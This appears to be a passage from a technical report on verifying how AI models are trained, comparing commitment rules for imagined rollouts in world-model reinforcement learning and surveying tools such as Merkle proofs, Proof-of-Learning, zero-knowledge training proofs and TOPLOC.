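Existing planners usually optimize a sequence of actions and leave the policy's weights unchanged. Deb and colleagues instead keep updating the policy throughout deployment. They report consistent gains over strong offline methods on 18 D4RL locomotion datasets and six AntMaze datasets. The main drawback is the computation needed before each action, mostly to generate rollouts and calculate weight changes. A faster version, which generates each predicted state in a single step, keeps much of the improvement.

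This method falls between offline and online learning. The world model never learns from new data, and the weight updates use predicted rewards rather than observed ones. But the imagined rollouts start from real states that the agent reached through its own recent actions, so new on-policy information from the real environment still affects the weights.

If training is considered to end at deployment, the method complies with the rule, even though the policy keeps changing afterward. If any change to the weights counts as training, the method breaks the rule as soon as the agent updates its policy from a newly observed state. A planner that searches only for a sequence of actions would comply under both definitions, even if it used the same world model and looked just as far ahead.

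## What would a verifier need to see to detect training inside a learned model?

A verifier would need to see where each training example came from, what each weight update was meant to improve, and whether the current policy helped generate the data. A hash of the real dataset shows none of this. Existing protocols can check some of this information, but most assume the developer has all the training data before training starts.

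How much a verifier needs to see also depends on the rule. A rule that covers only real data permits imagined rollouts, so a verifier can't tell from compliance whether a developer used them. Stricter rules could forbid the rollouts or require the developer to disclose them.

### Three commitment rules

A real-data rule requires the developer to commit only its real data, so it permits imagined rollouts.

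An every-example rule requires the developer to commit, before training, every example that any weight update will use. It forbids rollouts by the current policy because they can't exist until that policy does. The developer could still generate and commit some rollouts in advance, such as the random-action rollouts in MOPO's jumping test.

A whole-recipe rule requires the developer to commit the training code, the reward, the data generator, the starting weights and the random seeds, along with the real data. It permits imagined rollouts but discloses them to anyone who may open the commitment. The rollouts don't exist when the developer makes the commitment, but the recipe determines them. Anyone who reran the recipe on hardware that gave identical results would get the same world model, rollouts and policy.

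These rules also affect the common practices of training on synthetic data, which a model or program generates, and distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The table follows from the definitions of the rules and assumes that a model's outputs don't count as real data.

| Practice | Real-data rule | Every-example rule | Whole-recipe rule |
|---|---|---|---|
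| Imagined rollouts by the current policy | Permitted | Forbidden | Disclosed |
| New real experience during training | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Synthetic data generated before training | Permitted | Permitted if committed | Disclosed |
| Synthetic data generated during training | Permitted | Forbidden | Disclosed |
| Distillation from a teacher's saved outputs | Permitted | Permitted if committed | Disclosed |
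| Distillation in which a teacher corrects the student's latest outputs | Permitted | Forbidden | Disclosed |
| Reinforcement learning on math problems with stored answers | Permitted | Forbidden | Disclosed |

The whole-recipe rule forbids new real experience because no recipe can determine in advance how a real environment will respond.

The every-example rule would also forbid training that involves no world model, such as a language model learning from its own answers to math problems. The rule also needs a careful definition of "example". Dreamer 4 mixes random noise into the recorded frames when it trains its world model. If each noisy frame counts as a separate example, the rule forbids this ordinary training step unless the developer can commit the noise as well.

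The timing of the commitment also matters, because if the developer could commit each batch just before using it, the every-example rule would make the developer disclose imagined rollouts but would not forbid them.

The whole-recipe rule avoids these problems but restricts how developers work. If training became unstable halfway through a run and a developer lowered the learning rate, they would have to record the change as an amendment.

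### Proving what is in a dataset

With a single hash of a whole log, a verifier needs the entire log to check one entry. A Merkle tree lets the verifier check entries separately.

Suppose the warehouse log contains eight trips. The owner hashes each trip, then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four new hashes. Repeating this gives two hashes and then one, called the root. Publishing the root commits the owner to all eight trips.

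To prove that trip 3 is in the log, the owner reveals that trip and three hashes: one for trip 4, one for trips 1 and 2 together, and one for trips 5 to 8. The verifier combines them and checks that the result matches the published root. The number of hashes grows slowly with the size of the dataset. Proving that one frame is among the 183 million in Dreamer 4's dataset would take 28 hashes, or 896 bytes at 32 bytes each.

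A Merkle root can prove that an example belongs to the committed dataset. A verifier also needs evidence about the training run, because the root doesn't show whether the developer trained on that example or used data from outside the dataset.

### Re-running selected steps

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to provide such evidence. The method is meant to help developers prove that they trained a disputed model and check work they outsourced to other machines.

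The trainer saves the model's weights every k steps, along with the settings, a list of the examples in each batch and a hash of those examples. To check part of the run, the verifier loads one set of saved weights, repeats the next k updates and compares the result with the next saved weights. Hardware introduces small numerical differences, so the verifier accepts any result within a chosen distance of the saved weights.

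The verifier checks the largest weight changes in each epoch (one pass through the data) because errors in a false record should be easier to detect there. If an epoch has 1,000 steps and the verifier repeats five stretches of ten steps, it repeats 5% of the training. Each epoch's sample contains different examples, so over ten epochs the verifier would expect to see about 40% of the data (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

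The method covers training on a dataset fixed before the run, so the published procedure has no step for checking examples that the model generates during training.

*Proof-of-Learning*, by Jia and colleagues, also requires a run that starts from existing weights to include a proof for the run that produced them. A commitment rule must likewise cover linked runs as well as single ones.

The security analysis assumes a forger who wants to use less computing power than honest training would take, but a developer trying to hide a rule violation might be willing to use more. Later researchers also found vulnerabilities in the original scheme.

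### Training transcripts and chip inspections

Shavit adapted the idea for governments that want to check large training runs. In his design, firmware on each specialized chip occasionally saves a hash of the model weights in the chip's memory. If an inspector later finds such a hash, the developer must supply a training transcript that leads to those weights.

The developer would also commit to parts of the transcript in advance. At the start of a run, the chip could log a hash of the settings and training batches. But Shavit notes that it is "not obvious" how to extend this to online reinforcement learning, where the developer can't know the training data ahead of time. Imagined rollouts raise the same problem.

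Shavit estimates that, for a developer with 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to sample 771 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3's, a language model from 2020, they would need to sample about 24,300 a year.

Most robot experiments on offline world models are far too small for this chip-monitoring system. NEUBAY needed about 10 hours on one graphics processor for a HalfCheetah dataset, whereas Shavit's figures imply that training GPT-3 would take 3,640 days on a single H100, a data-center chip. The system could still apply to very large world models or language agents.

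To protect trade secrets, the developer would first hand over only hashes of the transcript, then reveal the full contents on an isolated group of computers that both sides trust. The design also depends on secure firmware, physical inspections and a register of who owns each chip. Shavit leaves the central problem, an efficient and provably secure way to check a transcript, to future work.

### Committed seeds and memorized examples

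Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed tests for part of this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They use the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for a protocol that proves which data produced a model.

Their first tool ties the random seed to the dataset:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and ∘ joins the hashes end to end. The developer chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the examples.

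Changing one bit of one example would produce a different seed and an unrelated order. A verifier can test whether the saved weights fit the declared order better than a random one. A better fit is evidence that the developer trained on the declared dataset.

The second tool uses the fact that a model briefly memorizes what it has just learned. Choi and colleagues measure this for each example:

memorization = average loss on held-out examples − loss on this example

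The loss measures how badly the model predicts an example. If the average loss on held-out text is 3.2 and the loss on one training passage is 3.0, the passage has a memorization score of 0.2. In the experiments, the average score for a group of examples peaked at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on them and then faded. A verifier can therefore test whether the developer trained on the declared examples when it claimed to.

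Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and on Pythia language models with up to 1 billion. The effect was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training. Testing 1% of the examples took about 1.3% as much computation as the original run, not including any steps the verifier repeated.

The memorization test can only check examples the developer declares. If the developer also trained on undeclared rollouts, the verifier would have to find them by re-running parts of the training. In tests on GPT-2, re-running a segment detected the addition of 50% more text from the same source, or 5% more from a different one.

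To run these tests, the verifier has to see the data, code and weights, and needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. Choi and colleagues describe the tests as heuristics and do not prove that they always work.

They also state that the protocol doesn't apply to methods that train several models together, or to online or reinforcement learning, where the data are unknown in advance. It might cover the first two phases of Dreamer 4, which learn from recorded play, but not the third, which trains the policy on imagined rollouts. It doesn't cover RAMBO, which uses reinforcement learning and trains its world model and policy together.

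Choi and colleagues describe an extension for a developer who receives datasets one after another and uses a new seed for each. Imagined rollouts also arrive in batches, and each round of RWM-U's policy training produces 409,600 imagined steps. But the seed would fix only the order in which the policy learned from those steps. A verifier would still need evidence that the declared policy and world model had generated the steps.

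### Proofs that keep the recipe private

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about a computation without revealing its private inputs. For example, the developer could keep the data and weights secret while proving that an update followed the procedure it had committed to.

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose such a system for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large fixed collection of text. It works in four steps:

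1. The developer publishes a commitment to the dataset, the starting weights and a private specification of the training procedure.
2. During training, the developer's chips compute Merkle roots for selected intermediate results. A separate device also hashes the messages between machines.
3. The verifier picks a training step and a random sample of entries from its calculations.
4. The developer repeats the step and proves that the sampled entries follow from the committed values.

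The verifier can check a large calculation with a fairly small sample. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that a sample of 4,605 entries contains none of them is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that the system would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, but they have not measured this at that size. Most of the extra cost comes from making the chips' calculations exactly repeatable, which they report adds 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s.

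Earlier systems proved much smaller computations. VeriLoRA, for example, took about 250 seconds to prove a single step of fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model, and it used simplified arithmetic instead of the chips' own. According to Peigné and colleagues, no one has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines the weight updates, for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic. They consider producing one the riskiest part of their plan and expect a usable prototype to take about three years.

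The verifier would have to trust the cryptography and the device that monitors the network, which can't see messages between chips in the same machine. It wouldn't need to rely on the developer's account of the run.

The current design covers only pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every input. Peigné and colleagues list reinforcement learning after pretraining as an open problem because the model generates its own training data. To cover it, the developer would have to commit to the seed for each rollout and prove that the committed policy and seed produce the stored text. The developer would also have to commit to the reward, which could mean including a reward program in the specification or making a separate commitment for the training run of a learned reward model.

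A verifier would probably need to treat a world model the same way as a learned reward model. The verifier would have to confirm how the developer trained the world model and that the declared version produced each imagined observation.

The system could also help a regulator that wanted to forbid imagined training altogether. The developer could commit in advance to a claim, such as that the run has no reinforcement-learning phase, and the proofs would enforce it throughout the run without revealing the full specification. The regulator would first have to define reinforcement learning precisely enough for a program to recognize it.

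### A signed record of every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that records every update but re-runs only a random sample. Each record contains a hash of the training batch and short fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update. The records form a signed chain, so changing one would invalidate those after it.

The trainer's own machines re-run the sampled updates during training. The verifier then checks the resulting certificate, which takes much less computing power than repeating the training.

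Liu and Sharma re-ran about 1% of updates in their main tests, which would be enough to detect a violation that continued through a long run. MOReL, for example, used 1,000 policy updates for the Ant robot. If every update departed from the declared procedure, the chance that a 1% sample would miss them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

The method has been practical at a moderate scale. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

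These results depend on a small attestation program that signs the records on the trainer's machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge, copy or alter this program. Their formal proof assumes a cryptographically secure version, but the faster version in their experiments relies on disguising the program's code.

The performance tests used ordinary pretraining, but Liu and Sharma say the method works for any closed update function, meaning one whose result depends only on its declared inputs. A policy update on a stored batch of imagined rollouts fits this description, so the method could probably record it too.

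A recorded hash of a training batch would show that the developer used that batch. A verifier with the committed dataset could check whether the batch contained examples that aren't in the dataset. But the verifier couldn't tell from the hash alone whether an extra example came from a world model, another language model or a real robot.

### Checking rollouts from untrusted machines

A verifier can check where generated data came from by testing whether a particular model produced it. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) did this in *INTELLECT-2* while training a 32-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning on math and programming problems. Outside contributors' machines generated the answers, and central machines used them to update the model. The contributors were untrusted, so the system had to confirm that each answer came from the right version of the model.

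It used TOPLOC, a method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, designed for checking the output of language models:

1. While generating text, the contributor's machine saves a fingerprint every 32 tokens (words or parts of words). The fingerprint encodes the 128 largest values in the model's final internal layer.
2. A validator runs the finished text through the declared model and calculates the same values.
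3. The validator accepts the text if the two sets of values are close enough.

Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 bytes for the full set of values from Llama 3.1 8B. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the validator can process all the tokens at once. The tolerance in the last step allows for small differences between graphics processors.

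Ong and colleagues tested the method on three language models, including Llama 3.1 8B. It detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in their tests, with no false alarms. In INTELLECT-2, creating the fingerprints slowed text generation by about 1%.

Jaghouar and colleagues also checked which problems each contributor answered. The system calculated a seed from the machine's address, the training step and the number of answers that machine had already submitted. The seed determined which problems the machine received, so the validator could reproduce the selection.

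This system covers data generated during training, but it checks the contributors, not the developer, and treats the validator and the central training machines as trusted. A regulator would need to run the validator itself, receive the weights of each policy version and confirm that the developer had submitted every rollout. TOPLOC can't confirm that last point, because it only checks whether a declared model generated the text it is given.

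For a language agent in a simulated environment, TOPLOC could in principle check both the agent's actions and the environment's replies. Ong and colleagues didn't test it on the small networks that predict a robot's movements or on models that generate video.

### What imagined training would look like in a transcript

A complete transcript would let a verifier look for signs of training inside a learned model. The following signs are an inference from how methods such as MOReL and Dreamer 4 work, and no one has tested them as a detection method:

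- **A reward or value objective.** The updates use rewards, advantages or value estimates, or a filter selects successful attempts for the policy to copy.
- **Generated sequences in the updates.** The batches contain states, images or text that a model produced and that are not in the committed data.
- **Generation that alternates with updates.** The program generates sequences with the latest weights, updates those weights and then generates more.

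Each sign also appears in other kinds of training:

| Training | Reward or value objective | Generated sequences | Generation alternates with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy training in MOReL, RWM-U and Dreamer 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MOPO's jumping test, with random actions | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| CQL | Yes | No | No |
| Training RWM-U's world model on its own predictions | No | Yes | Yes |
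| Distillation from a teacher's saved outputs | No | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning on math problems | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reinforcement learning on math problems has all three signs but no world model. To distinguish the two cases, the verifier has to find out what responds to the policy's actions. In MOReL, a learned model responds to each action, whereas in math training a program only grades the answer. A hand-written simulator also responds to each action, but it uses programmed rules instead of learned weights.

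The transcript must identify the source of every observation, including the version of any model that produced it. If the source is a learned world model, the verifier also needs a transcript of that model's training to confirm that the training depended only on the permitted data.

With full access to the training batches, the every-example rule would be the easiest of the three to check. A verifier could compare each example with the committed Merkle root, and any mismatch would be a violation. The verifier would not need to understand the reward or identify a world model.

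The real-data rule would be harder to check, even though it forbids less. An imagined transition can look exactly like a recorded one, so the verifier would have to trace each uncommitted example to its source to confirm that it wasn't new real data. To do that, the verifier would need much of the same information as for the whole-recipe rule, including the world model, the random seeds and the code that generated the rollouts.
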